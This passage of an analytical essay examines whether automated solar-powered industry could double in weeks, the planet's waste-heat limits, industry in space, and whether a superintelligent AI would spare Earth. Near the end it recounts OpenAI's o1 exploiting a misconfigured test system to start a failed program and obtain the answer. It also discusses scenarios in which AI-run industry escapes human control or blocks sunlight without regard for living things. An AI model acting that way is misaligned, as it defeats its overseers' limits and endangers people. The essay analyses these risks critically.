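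The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually measure the value of everything people buy, including childcare and haircuts, while Binder counts only physical output. Childcare could hold back economic growth without slowing steel production, so the weak links that matter here are those in the industrial supply chain.

Chip-making is an obvious candidate for a bottleneck. A reader of Part 1 argued that such a complicated industry would be hard to expand so quickly, even with enormous spending. Binder answered that chips account for little of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity could make up for long delays. He conceded that he had not investigated the problem in detail. His broad industry categories could also obscure it, because an input can be essential even if it is a small part of the total, as reducers are in humanoid robots.

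Another objection is that demand for materials would drive up prices and interest rates. Binder accepts that the prices of physical goods would rise at first, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little to slow growth. But no industry can produce more land, which his tables of equipment and buildings leave out, and solar power would eventually make it scarce. Higher prices could hurt people long before they stopped the automated industry from growing.

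Some readers of Part 1 asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that growth doesn't require consumers. Countries could use the factories for an arms race, and an AI that controlled the factories could keep building more for its own purposes. Demand matters more in an economy that people control, where owners might see no reason to keep expanding.

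Governments could also restrict the technology. Binder thinks they would slow it down but struggle to stop it, because a country that allowed automated factories would soon outproduce one that didn't. This is a political prediction, and input-output tables offer little evidence for it. They show what a country would give up by refusing the technology, but not whether governments would agree to refuse it together or enforce the agreement.

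These calculations do not show how likely an industrial explosion is. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, wrote that Binder had shown it was possible but had said very little about its likelihood. In an earlier report, Open Philanthropy responded to the objection that growth of 30 per cent a year is far outside the observed range by arguing that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out a change, particularly since growth has sped up before. Even so, Binder's doubling times apply only if machines can do all the necessary work, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

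## How fast a solar power system could pay back its own energy

Switching to solar power slows Binder's automated industry because a panel has to run for a long time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. That period is its energy payback time. A panel that takes 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days.

Suppose an industry owns 100 of these panels and uses all their electricity to make more. They produce 1,000 MJ a day, enough for ten new panels, so the stock grows by 10 per cent a day and doubles in about a week. Adding robots would not speed up growth, because there would be no energy left to run them. If *T* is the payback time, the growth rate is at most 1/*T* and the doubling time is at least 0.69 *T*. An industry that reinvests a fraction *f* of its energy grows at *f*/*T*.

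The solar industry once ran into this limit, a problem known as energy cannibalism. As No Tech Magazine's *Energy cannibalism* (2012) explains, if power plants take five years to generate as much energy as it took to build them, and their number grows by 20 per cent a year, building new ones uses all the energy the existing ones produce. According to R&D World's *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (2013), Stanford researchers estimated that 2012 was probably the first year since the solar boom began in which the world's panels generated more energy than factories used to make new ones. The industry could grow so fast because other power plants, mostly burning fossil fuels, supplied the extra energy. An automated industry could also draw on other power plants at first, but only until it outgrew the existing power supply.

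Silicon panels now take about a year to repay the energy used to make them and last about 20 years, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026). *Energy and Carbon Payback Times for Modern U.S. Utility Photovoltaic Systems*, from the US government laboratory NREL, gives 0.5 years for a large solar farm in Phoenix and 1.2 years for one in Seattle, including disposal. Studies like this usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which can shorten the payback time. That credit would not apply to an industry that ran entirely on its own panels. Binder calculates a payback time of about 1.6 years for that case, so the power supply could not double in less than 13 months.

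### A solar farm built to last a year

Most of a silicon panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. A typical panel weighs roughly 11 kilograms per square metre, mostly glass. In Part 4 of his series, Binder describes a one-year solar power system that omits nearly all of that mass. He designed it with Claude's help.

His panel is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower absorbs near-infrared.

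A square metre of this film weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 MJ to make. The plastic accounts for nearly half of that energy, and a thin coating of aluminium oxide that keeps out moisture accounts for almost 30 per cent. Binder assumes a sunny site that averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, an efficiency of 25 per cent, and a further loss of a fifth to dust, heat and wiring. The film's average output is then

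200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre,

and it repays its energy in about 28 hours.

Recovering the energy used to build the rest of the system takes much longer. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for a long-distance line of bare aluminium wires on steel towers. A higher voltage can carry the same power with less current, and losses rise with the square of the current, so the wires can be thinner, but the towers must be taller. Binder finds that lines at about ±500,000 volts relative to the ground take the least energy to build.

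The design uses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust again, which releases electricity. These batteries return only about 55 per cent of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for lithium batteries, but they contain about a tenth as much processed material for the same storage. Building an iron-air battery takes 3.8 MJ for every MJ it can deliver per cycle. More than a third of that energy goes into the first charge, because turning the ore into metal takes three electrons per iron atom, while turning the rust that forms later back into metal takes only two.

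The table shows the energy needed to build a system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line. An energy input of 1 MJ per watt gives a payback time of a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The split between the field equipment and the line is approximate.

| Part | Energy to build (MJ per watt delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables and converters in the field | 0.07 | 0.8 |
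| Power line | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Distance affects the payback time more than anything else in this design. With batteries, the payback time is 4.3 days if the factories stand beside the panels and 28 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away. Leaving out the batteries saves energy over short distances, but over 1,000 kilometres it raises the payback time to 12.3 days. The line then has to carry all the power at midday and none at night, so it needs much thicker wires.

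Making every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, its Gibbs floor, would cut the payback time from 10.4 days to 3.4. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but he thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many materials and parts.

### From payback time to doubling time

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power supply to double in about a week if factories took no energy to build and everything happened instantly. Binder corrects for both assumptions, and the table adds the corrections one at a time for the same system.

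| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the power system | 7 days |
| Time to process the materials and install the parts | 9 days |
| Energy in the factories and time to build them | 16 days |
| Delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain | up to about a month |

Processing takes only 2.4 days on average, weighted by energy. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but these metals account for little of the total. The delay still matters because half-finished parts can't yet produce energy. In an industry that grows by 8 per cent a day, spending energy 2.4 days early has the same effect on growth as using about a fifth more energy without the delay.

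The factories make a bigger difference. For example, building a cell to smelt aluminium for the power line takes 2.6 million MJ, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 million MJ, so building the cell takes as much energy as making about 16 days' worth of aluminium. Spread over decades of production, the energy used to build the cell would be negligible. But if industry doubled every 13 days, its average machine would be only 19 days old, and building the cell would add about 86 per cent to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

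Binder makes this calculation for 36 processes. If *g* is the growth rate per day, their factories add 154*g* days to the payback time, so

*g*(10.4 + 154*g*) = 1.

This gives growth of 5.4 per cent a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build. The hottest, such as the aluminium cells, would take up to five weeks, partly because their linings crack if they heat up too fast. With construction and processing times included, the doubling time rises to 16 days.

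The last correction covers loading, waiting and transport. Binder compares four designs, with or without batteries, and with factories beside the panels or 1,000 kilometres away. Even with a 12-day delay at each link, the designs' doubling times stay between about ten days and a month.

### Whether the cells would last

The perovskite film is the least proven part of the design. Silicon panels have worked outdoors for decades, whereas heat, moisture and ultraviolet light can break perovskites down within weeks. Researchers described more than 43,000 perovskite devices between 2015 and 2025, but Patiño López, Rivera Botia and colleagues found only about 60 publications that tested any outdoors (*The long road to outdoor stability*, 2026).

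Some perovskite modules last well behind glass. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance*, followed 20 small modules in eastern China for three years and found that their efficiency fell by only 2.83 per cent. The company that made the modules ran the test.

An independent test had less consistent results. *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* (2026), from the European Commission's research centre, describes two glass-covered modules that spent a year outdoors in northern Italy. According to pv magazine, one module's efficiency fell from a peak of over 15 per cent to 12 or 13 per cent, while the other's dropped below 7 per cent.

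Perovskite cells degrade faster in hot, sunny places, where a fast-growing solar industry would most want to build. Patiño López and colleagues describe a comparison in which sealed cells began to fall apart within weeks in Cyprus and Israel but showed no such damage after two and a half years in Germany. pv magazine reported another test in Cyprus, in which the best of several tiny modules kept 78 per cent of its efficiency after a year. The longest outdoor record known to Patiño López and colleagues was four years, in Berlin, with a loss of 15 per cent. *Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring of (Lab- and Industry-scale) Perovskite-Based Solar Cells* (Ulbrich, Remec and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same laboratory now has a series lasting five and a half years.

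None of this shows that Binder's film would last, because glass provides much of the protection. Zhang and colleagues sealed their modules between two sheets of glass, each 3.2 millimetres thick. Together the sheets weigh about 16 kilograms per square metre, 160 times as much as Binder's whole film. Making glass takes roughly 10 to 15 MJ per kilogram, so adding the sheets to Binder's system would raise its payback time from about 10 days to between 80 and 115 days. The power supply would then take at least eight to eleven weeks to double, before the corrections for factories and delays.

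Plastic is harder to seal than glass because it expands more than the layers on top of it when it warms up, which can open small cracks and let moisture in. *Efficient inverted FA-Cs perovskite solar modules fabricated by blade-coating on PET foil* (Wąsiak-Maciejak, Ścigaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that modules on plastic, with a foil that lets almost no water through, kept 80 per cent of their efficiency after 1,026 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent humidity. PV Tech's *Study highlights role of barrier film in maintaining perovskite PV cell stability* describes a similar test in which the module with the best moisture barrier kept 84 per cent, while those with weaker barriers stopped working after 1,000 hours. Binder's energy figure for the barrier assumes faster ways of applying it than makers of flexible electronics use today, so the barrier's quality is a critical assumption.

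His cells also contain two perovskites, a type that researchers have tested for much shorter periods. In *Highly stable all-perovskite tandem solar cells with targeted conversion of tin–lead surfaces* (2026), such cells kept 90.3 per cent of their efficiency after 500 hours in a demanding laboratory test. Peleg's *New additive enables thermally stable MA-free all-perovskite tandem solar modules* (2026) describes small modules that kept 90 per cent after 200 hours of heat and humidity. Laboratory tests like these are an uncertain guide. Orooji, Laufer and colleagues point out that such tests hold conditions constant, while real cells go through days, nights and seasons.

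But the film wouldn't need to last a full year for the power supply to grow quickly. If the supply doubled every 16 days, 98 per cent of the film in use would be less than three months old, so film that failed at three months would barely slow growth. Durability would matter more once growth stopped, because the industry would have to replace all its film four times a year instead of once. Some current modules have lasted more than three months outdoors. Perovskite-Info's *UtmoLight completes 172-day perovskite module field test* reports that a Chinese manufacturer found no significant loss in output over 172 days, though the result comes from the company itself.

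Low efficiency would be an even smaller problem. If the film were 15 per cent efficient instead of 25, its part of the payback time would rise from 1.8 days to 3. The battery catalyst is also unproven over a year, since experiments have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. But Binder calculates that simpler catalysts would only lower the battery's efficiency from 55 to about 50 per cent.

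### What the estimate leaves out

Cloudy weather would require either more batteries or factories that could stop. The energy in Binder's batteries implies that they hold about half a day's output, enough for a normal night. Each extra day of storage would add about four days to the payback time, so a three-day reserve would roughly double it. Many factories could pause until the sun returned, but the metal in an aluminium smelting cell solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours.

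The factory estimates are also uncertain. Claude estimated the lightest plant that could carry out each process for a year and how long it would take to build. Binder compared the ten most important factories with the closest American industries. Most of the estimated factories were between one and six times lighter for the same work, but the final transport fleet was 19 times lighter. When he replaced all of these estimates with figures for today's factories, the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days. That figure leaves out delays, so the actual doubling time would be longer, but still far shorter than the 13 months for silicon panels.

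A larger gap is that Binder models only the power supply and what it takes to build it. He includes the energy in the machines that install the panels, but not the long supply chains behind robots, vehicles and computer chips, which he thinks could be a tighter limit. He calculates that with present methods and fuels, free energy would shorten industry's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. The solar design therefore removes one obstacle to doubling in weeks, but it doesn't show that an economy could grow that fast, or that anyone will build the necessary robots.

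Even the film is far from being produced on this scale. pv magazine Australia's *Renshine Solar hits 27.5% efficiency for flexible all-perovskite solar cell* (2025) describes a Chinese company that could make 150 megawatts of perovskite modules a year and planned a much larger factory for 2026. Those modules were 20 per cent efficient. The 150 megawatts was their output in full sun, so their average output would be several times lower.

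At first, the system would need little land. World electricity demand averages 3.1 TW, according to the University of Michigan (2026). Binder's film delivers about 26 watts per square metre after storage and transmission losses, so it could meet that demand from about 117,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Malawi.

The system would also produce little waste while it grew quickly, since almost all the film would be new. Once growth stopped, an 18 TW system would discard nearly 70 million tonnes of film a year, about a fifth of the plastic waste people now produce. The film would contain about 1.1 million tonnes of lead, or 1.6 grams per square metre. If all of it leaked into the top ten centimetres of soil, it would add about 12 milligrams per kilogram each year, compared with a natural level of roughly 20. Recycling could prevent this and recover scarce elements, but Binder doesn't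 count the energy it would take.

If the doubling continued from a 1 GW pilot plant, the film would cover all the land on Earth after 22 or 23 doublings, when capacity reached 6,000 TW. This assumes that manufacturers could find substitutes for scarce elements such as iodine. The doublings would take about a year at 16 days each, or nearly two years at a month each. At the faster rate, the film would cover an area as large as all the world's cropland about seven weeks before it covered all the land.

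## Waste heat as a limit on growth on Earth

If Binder's solar film covered all the land on Earth, nearly all of the 6,000 TW it generated would end up as heat. As in Freitas's calculation, the Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more.

### The Earth's heat balance

About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30 per cent of it, and the planet absorbs the other 121,000 TW, an average of 238 watts per square metre of its surface. Heat from the interior adds 47 TW, which is more than twice the power people use but far less than sunlight supplies. For the average temperature to stay steady, the Earth must radiate as much energy as it absorbs.

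By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a perfect radiator gives off *σT*⁴ watts, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins and *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Doubling this temperature therefore multiplies the radiated power by 16.

Without greenhouse gases, the Earth's average temperature would be 255 K (−18 °C), at which a surface radiates 238 watts per square metre. The actual average is about 288 K (15 °C), at which the surface radiates 390 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and clouds absorb most of this radiation and send part of it back down, so only 61 per cent as much leaves the top of the atmosphere.

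### Waste heat today

People use about 20 TW of power, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) compares this with the warming caused by greenhouse gases, which is nearly 70 times as much, at roughly 2.7 watts per square metre. All data centres together account for about 0.0001 watts per square metre. Even a data centre that runs on gas causes more warming through its carbon dioxide than through its waste heat. Within a year, the carbon dioxide from burning gas traps more heat than the burning released, and much of that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

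A 2026 preprint nevertheless gives waste heat a deadline. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, claim that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They start from the 0.3 °C of warming that they say remains before the world reaches 1.5 °C, and multiply it by the Earth's effective heat capacity:

0.3 °C × 4.76 × 10²³ J per °C ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ J.

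The Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year over its whole surface.

The arithmetic is right, but almost all of that imbalance is sunlight trapped by greenhouse gases. Zhu and Zhu accept that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's heat is a minor factor at present, but in their equation they treat the whole imbalance as human waste heat, which a more efficient economy could reduce. If all the energy people use stayed on Earth as heat, it would take about 225 years to add up to 1.4 × 10²³ joules, and the energy used by data centres alone would take more than 80,000 years.

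In the paper's fastest scenario, AI's heat shortens the time until 1.5 °C of warming to four or five years. That would take an average of 200 to 430 TW of extra heat over the whole period, 10 to 20 times the world's total energy use. The world may well pass 1.5 °C on roughly the schedule the paper gives, but greenhouse gases would be the reason. Also, 1.5 °C is not a known point of ecological collapse. The damage increases with each fraction of a degree, and scientists are unsure at what temperatures abrupt changes would occur.

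### How much power would bring the surface to boiling point

Waste heat becomes important only when industry is far larger. The simplest way to estimate how much larger is to assume that the same share of the surface's radiation always escapes to space. The extra power needed to hold the surface at a temperature *T* is then

*P* = 121,000 TW × [(*T*/288)⁴ − 1].

For 373 K (100 °C), the bracket equals 1.81 and the extra power is about 220,000 TW (2.2 × 10¹⁷ watts), or 11,000 times present energy use. If each fusion plant released 3 GW of heat, as a large nuclear reactor does today, it would take about 73 million plants to supply that power.

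This estimate is far too generous, because the share of surface radiation that escapes to space would shrink as the planet warmed. Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for every degree of warming, and water vapour is a strong greenhouse gas. In hot, wet air, almost no radiation from the surface reaches space directly. The radiation that escapes comes from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature hardly changes as the surface warms. Climate models suggest that a planet with oceans can therefore radiate only about 280 watts per square metre, however hot its surface becomes, until the oceans have evaporated.

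The Earth already radiates 238 watts per square metre and can radiate only about 42 more, or roughly 20,000 TW in total. Above that level, it could not shed the extra heat and the surface would keep warming, a process called a runaway greenhouse. The limit is uncertain because clouds could raise or lower it, and dry regions such as deserts let more radiation escape. Still, the estimated danger point is near 1,000 times present energy use, rather than 11,000 times.

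### Boiling the oceans

In the fictional ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, fusion plants multiply until the oceans boil away. According to *Forget woke chatbots*, Yudkowsky argued on the podcast *Hard Fork* that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, the Earth could not radiate the heat fast enough and "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

The oceans contain about 1.37 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average temperature of roughly 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of it to 100 °C takes 0.38 MJ, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 MJ. The total for all the water is

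1.37 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ J.

Fuel supply would not limit growth, because seawater contains so much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion plants could use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that fusing all of it would release 1.6 × 10³¹ joules, over 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans.

Time is a bigger problem. The table shows the eventual warming in the simple model and how long the oceans would take to boil if all the extra heat went into the water.

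| Extra heat | Multiple of present energy use | Warming in the simple model | Time to boil the oceans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 1 | 0.01 °C | 5.7 million years |
| 2,000 TW | 100 | 1.2 °C | 57,000 years |
| 20,000 TW | 1,000 | 11 °C | 5,700 years |
| 220,000 TW | 11,000 | 85 °C | 520 years |
| 10 million TW | 500,000 | 580 °C | 11 years |

In the first two rows, the oceans would never boil, because the Earth would warm a little and radiate the extra heat away. The times in the other rows are minimums, since some heat would always escape.

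As the oceans evaporated, the steam would stay in the atmosphere and press down on the remaining water, raising its boiling point. If all the water evaporated, the pressure at the surface would be about 260 times what it is now. The surface would be much hotter than 100 °C long before then, and at around 374 °C the last of the water would turn into a dense fluid that is neither liquid nor steam. The energy needed would still be of the same order as if the oceans boiled at 100 °C.

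One difficulty with the book's story, in which the Earth becomes too hot for people but not for factories, is that ordinary silicon electronics fail somewhere between 150 and 200 °C. Machines in hotter surroundings would have to pump heat out of their chips, which takes more power and releases more heat. Seawater would work as a coolant for a while, because each kilogram carries off 2.6 MJ as it evaporates. But the steam carries that heat only into the atmosphere, and most of the steam would come back down as hot rain.

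Boiling the oceans is physically possible, but an industry would need at least 1,000 times today's energy use to start and probably centuries to finish. An AI that wanted its factories to keep working would have good reasons to stop earlier.

### The much smaller warming that would kill people

People would die long before the oceans boiled. A resting person has to lose about 100 watts of heat, and in hot weather most of it is lost through sweating. Sweating stops helping when the air is so hot and humid that a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads about 35 °C. A healthy person in the shade would then overheat within hours, and experiments with volunteers suggest the real limit is several degrees lower. Climate models suggest that 11 or 12 °C of average warming would at times bring wet-cloth readings of 35 °C to most of the places where people now live, but crops would fail well before the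 warming reached that level.

The simple model also overstates the power needed to cause this warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, or about 2,000 TW. The simple model gives 1.2 °C of warming for that amount, whereas climate scientists expect about 3 °C, mostly because of extra water vapour and changes in clouds and ice. If waste heat had a similar effect, 4,000 TW would eventually warm the Earth by about 6 °C and 8,000 TW by about 12 °C. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, set a more cautious limit of about 1,000 TW for the whole planet.

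In the book's scenario, the heat would also kill everyone hundreds of years before the oceans boiled dry. With the heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu use, warming the surface by 12 °C takes about 6 × 10²⁴ joules. At 220,000 TW, this would take about ten months, or possibly less, since such rapid heating would not have time to reach the deep water. Boiling the oceans would take at least five centuries.

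Some people could survive in a much hotter world by using air conditioning or by moving to the poles or the mountains. But they would need electricity and food from an industrial system that they no longer controlled.

### How soon growth could reach the limit

Balbi and Lingam study hypothetical technological civilisations on Earth-like planets. They find that if energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, such a planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. They consider warming of 6 and 12 °C, and a surface temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), at which water vapour rises so high that the planet starts to lose its water to space.

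Their 1,000 years start when exponential growth began, around 1800 for the Earth, so more than a fifth have already passed. The table applies the simple fourth-power formula to their three temperatures, starting from 20 TW today. The middle growth rate is the average for world energy use between 1964 and 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith.

| Yearly growth in all energy use | 6 °C of warming | 12 °C of warming | Surface at 330 K |
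|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 years | 700 years | 840 years |
| 2.1% | 290 years | 330 years | 390 years |
| 15% | 42 years | 47 years | 56 years |

Adding the roughly 225 years since 1800 to the first row gives totals of about 850 to 1,070 years, which agrees well with Balbi and Lingam. Water vapour feedback would shorten all these times, but not by much. For example, if 12 °C of warming needed only 8,000 TW, growth of 1 per cent would reach that power in 600 years instead of 700.

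The weakest part of such calculations is the assumption that growth continues. Energy use in many rich countries has barely risen for two decades, although their economies have grown. But an industry run by machines might have no reason to level off in the same way, so the historical record is a poor guide to its energy use.

Nachtrieb and Smith reach a much more alarming figure. They define the "Kelvin Limit" as the point at which waste heat raises the surface to 373 K, and calculate that it could arrive in 67 years. They describe energy demand as *D* = *D*₀e<sup>*rt*</sup>, so the time to reach any limit is

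*t* = ln(limit ÷ *D*₀) ÷ *r*.

For the Kelvin Limit the logarithm is 10, and dividing 10 by a growth rate of 0.15 a year gives 67 years.

The growth rate and the starting demand cover different energy use. The 15 per cent is the recent growth of data centre demand, which Nachtrieb and Smith call AI demand and put at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. The starting demand, *D*₀, is 633 billion billion joules a year, all the energy the world produces, including the fuel in cars and steelworks. The 67-year estimate therefore depends on all human energy use growing as fast as data centre demand does now. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, overlooks this mismatch because it treats the starting demand as that of data centres alone.

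If only data centres' energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, the starting point is about 1.5 billion billion joules a year, over 400 times less than the world's total. The logarithm rises from 10 to 16, and the time from 67 years to 107. The difference is only 40 years because a quantity growing at that rate becomes 400 times larger in that time. The rest of the world's energy use hardly affects the answer, since at 2 per cent growth it would still be less than a thousandth of the total after 107 years.

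In their computer simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith use separate growth rates for demand from AI (15 per cent) and all other demand (2 per cent). They also list reasons why AI's growth might slow, including the price of electricity, better chips and a shortage of new training data.

Two other problems partly cancel the correction. The logarithm comes to 10 only if the surface starts at 255 K, the temperature of an Earth without greenhouse gases. Starting from the real 288 K shortens 107 years to about 103. The planet would also become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 373 K, as noted in the blog post. If a runaway greenhouse effect begins at 20,000 TW, data centres growing at 15 per cent a year would produce that much heat in about 86 years.

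Growth of 15 per cent a year for a century would multiply demand more than a million times. That is a poor guide to the AI industry's likely future, which depends on the grid connections, turbines and chip plants that now limit it. But 15 per cent a year is slow compared with the growth of the robot factories in Binder's calculations. If their energy use doubled every year from 20 TW, it would pass 4,000 TW in eight years and 20,000 TW in ten.

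### Solar power, fusion and reflectivity

The amount of heat added to the planet also depends on the energy source. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Part I (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that solar and wind power only redirect energy that the Earth receives anyway. Fossil fuels and nuclear power release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A fusion plant that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat to the planet for every watt of electricity, including the heat that the electricity becomes. A present-day fission plant adds about three.

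Solar power would add no heat at all if the panels reflected as much sunlight as the ground they covered. Most panels are darker than that. Bright desert sand reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight, and a dark panel perhaps 10 per cent. At a site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panel would make the ground absorb

200 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 50 watts per square metre

more than before. Binder's film delivers about 26 watts per square metre, so in a bright desert it could add nearly 2 watts of heat for each watt delivered, not much less than fusion. On farmland that reflects 20 per cent, it would add about 0.8 watts. On the sea, which is already dark, it would add almost nothing. These are upper estimates, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the reflected light on its way out.

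Covering all the land on Earth with dark solar film would generate 6,000 TW of electricity and increase the heat absorbed by roughly 4,000 TW, or 8 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is three times the present effect of greenhouse gases and enough to cause about 6 °C of warming after water vapour and other feedbacks. Generating the same electricity by fusion would release 15,000 TW of heat. Solar power would heat the Earth less, but people would lose the land they need for food before the heat became the main danger.

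Engineers could reduce the warming by designing panels that reflect the infrared light they can't use, or by making other surfaces brighter. If the Earth reflected 31 per cent of sunlight instead of 30, it would absorb about 1,700 TW less, and fusion could release that much heat without raising the average temperature.

An AI that didn't care about living things could block all sunlight with giant shades in space and release 121,000 TW of fusion heat on Earth without changing today's average temperature. Plants would die in the dark, and nearly everything that eats them would starve. Freitas rejected orbiting sunshades partly because they would devastate photosynthesis, but that wouldn't deter such an AI.

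### Moving industry into space

Industry in space could grow far beyond the Earth's heat limit, because its waste heat would never enter the atmosphere. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times what people use, and the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of it. Nachtrieb and Smith call building solar collectors in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand for energy keeps growing. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Even the Sun would not support exponential growth for long. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if world energy use grew by 15 per cent a year from today's level, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about 200 years.

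People often imagine that space is a good place to cool computers because it is cold. In fact a vacuum insulates, as a thermos flask does, and Zhu and Zhu warn that orbiting data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the size. A flat panel at 300 K (27 °C) that radiates from both faces, at 90 per cent of the ideal rate, sheds

2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square metre.

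A 1 GW data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of such radiator panels, plus pumps and pipes to spread the heat across them. At 350 K (77 °C), the area would fall to about 0.65 square kilometres, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. The panels would have to face away from the Sun, or they would absorb heat as well as shed it.

In the second part of their work, Zhu and Zhu argue that this slow way of losing heat prevents orbital computing from relieving the Earth on a useful scale, but the areas required don't support that. Solar panels that are 25 per cent efficient would need to cover about 2.9 square kilometres to supply the same gigawatt, more than twice the area of the radiators at 300 K. Anyone who could build the power supply could probably build the cooling too, although both would be expensive.

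Launching a data centre releases heat on Earth, and Zhu and Zhu point out that the data centre must stay in orbit long enough to offset it. A large methane-burning rocket such as SpaceX's Starship, carrying 100 tonnes, would use fuel containing about 500 MJ of energy for each kilogram of cargo. If each kilogram in orbit supported 50 watts of computing, it would take about four months to keep 500 MJ of heat off the Earth. The fuel's carbon dioxide would continue to cause warming after that, unless the methane came from a source that added none to the air.

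Moving only the power stations into space would not avoid the limit. If satellites collected sunlight that would have missed the Earth and beamed the energy down to factories on the ground, that energy would become heat there, just as fusion energy does. The factories and computers would have to move too, and their builders would first need a large industry on Earth to launch them or to start production from material on the Moon or asteroids.

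The size of that first industry would matter a great deal to people. About 8,000 TW of waste heat might warm the Earth by 12 °C, and machines in well-cooled buildings could keep working through that. Heat would not stop them from expanding until about 20,000 TW, where the runaway greenhouse begins, or until a higher level if they blocked some of the sunlight. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 8,000 to 20,000 TW in about 16 months. The oceans would delay the warming by some years, so its full effect on people could come after the machines had reached their limit.

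## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive

Machines that moved into space would have far more energy and material available than the Earth can supply. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, and the Earth makes up about three millionths of the solar system's mass. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often conclude that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone.

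Yudkowsky replied in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare Earth just because doing so would take little energy. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would reduce the energy it collects by a tiny fraction. He compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but won't send you $77, an equally tiny share of his wealth.

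The share comes from geometry. At the Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and the Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius. The fraction it receives is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m ÷ 2.99 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The Sun is not a point, so a gap in the collectors at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for people to see the whole Sun. It would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's light, though collectors farther out could catch most of what missed the Earth. If the collectors radiated their waste heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it now gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight itself. People would therefore survive only if the AI took them into account when designing the system.

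In his reply, Yudkowsky argues only that the size of the solar system doesn't give an AI a reason to leave people alive, even though doing so would take a small share of the available resources. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare what they need.

The reply also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that companies would not stop at an unambitious AI. If one escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the target program had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to start the program and get the answer. That is weaker evidence, because persistence at a set task is different from wanting ever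 more resources. Some programs trained only to win board games take longer than they need to once a win is secure, because their training doesn't reward winning faster. But one AI with an open-ended goal would be enough for the argument, unless others stopped it.

### What eight billion people need

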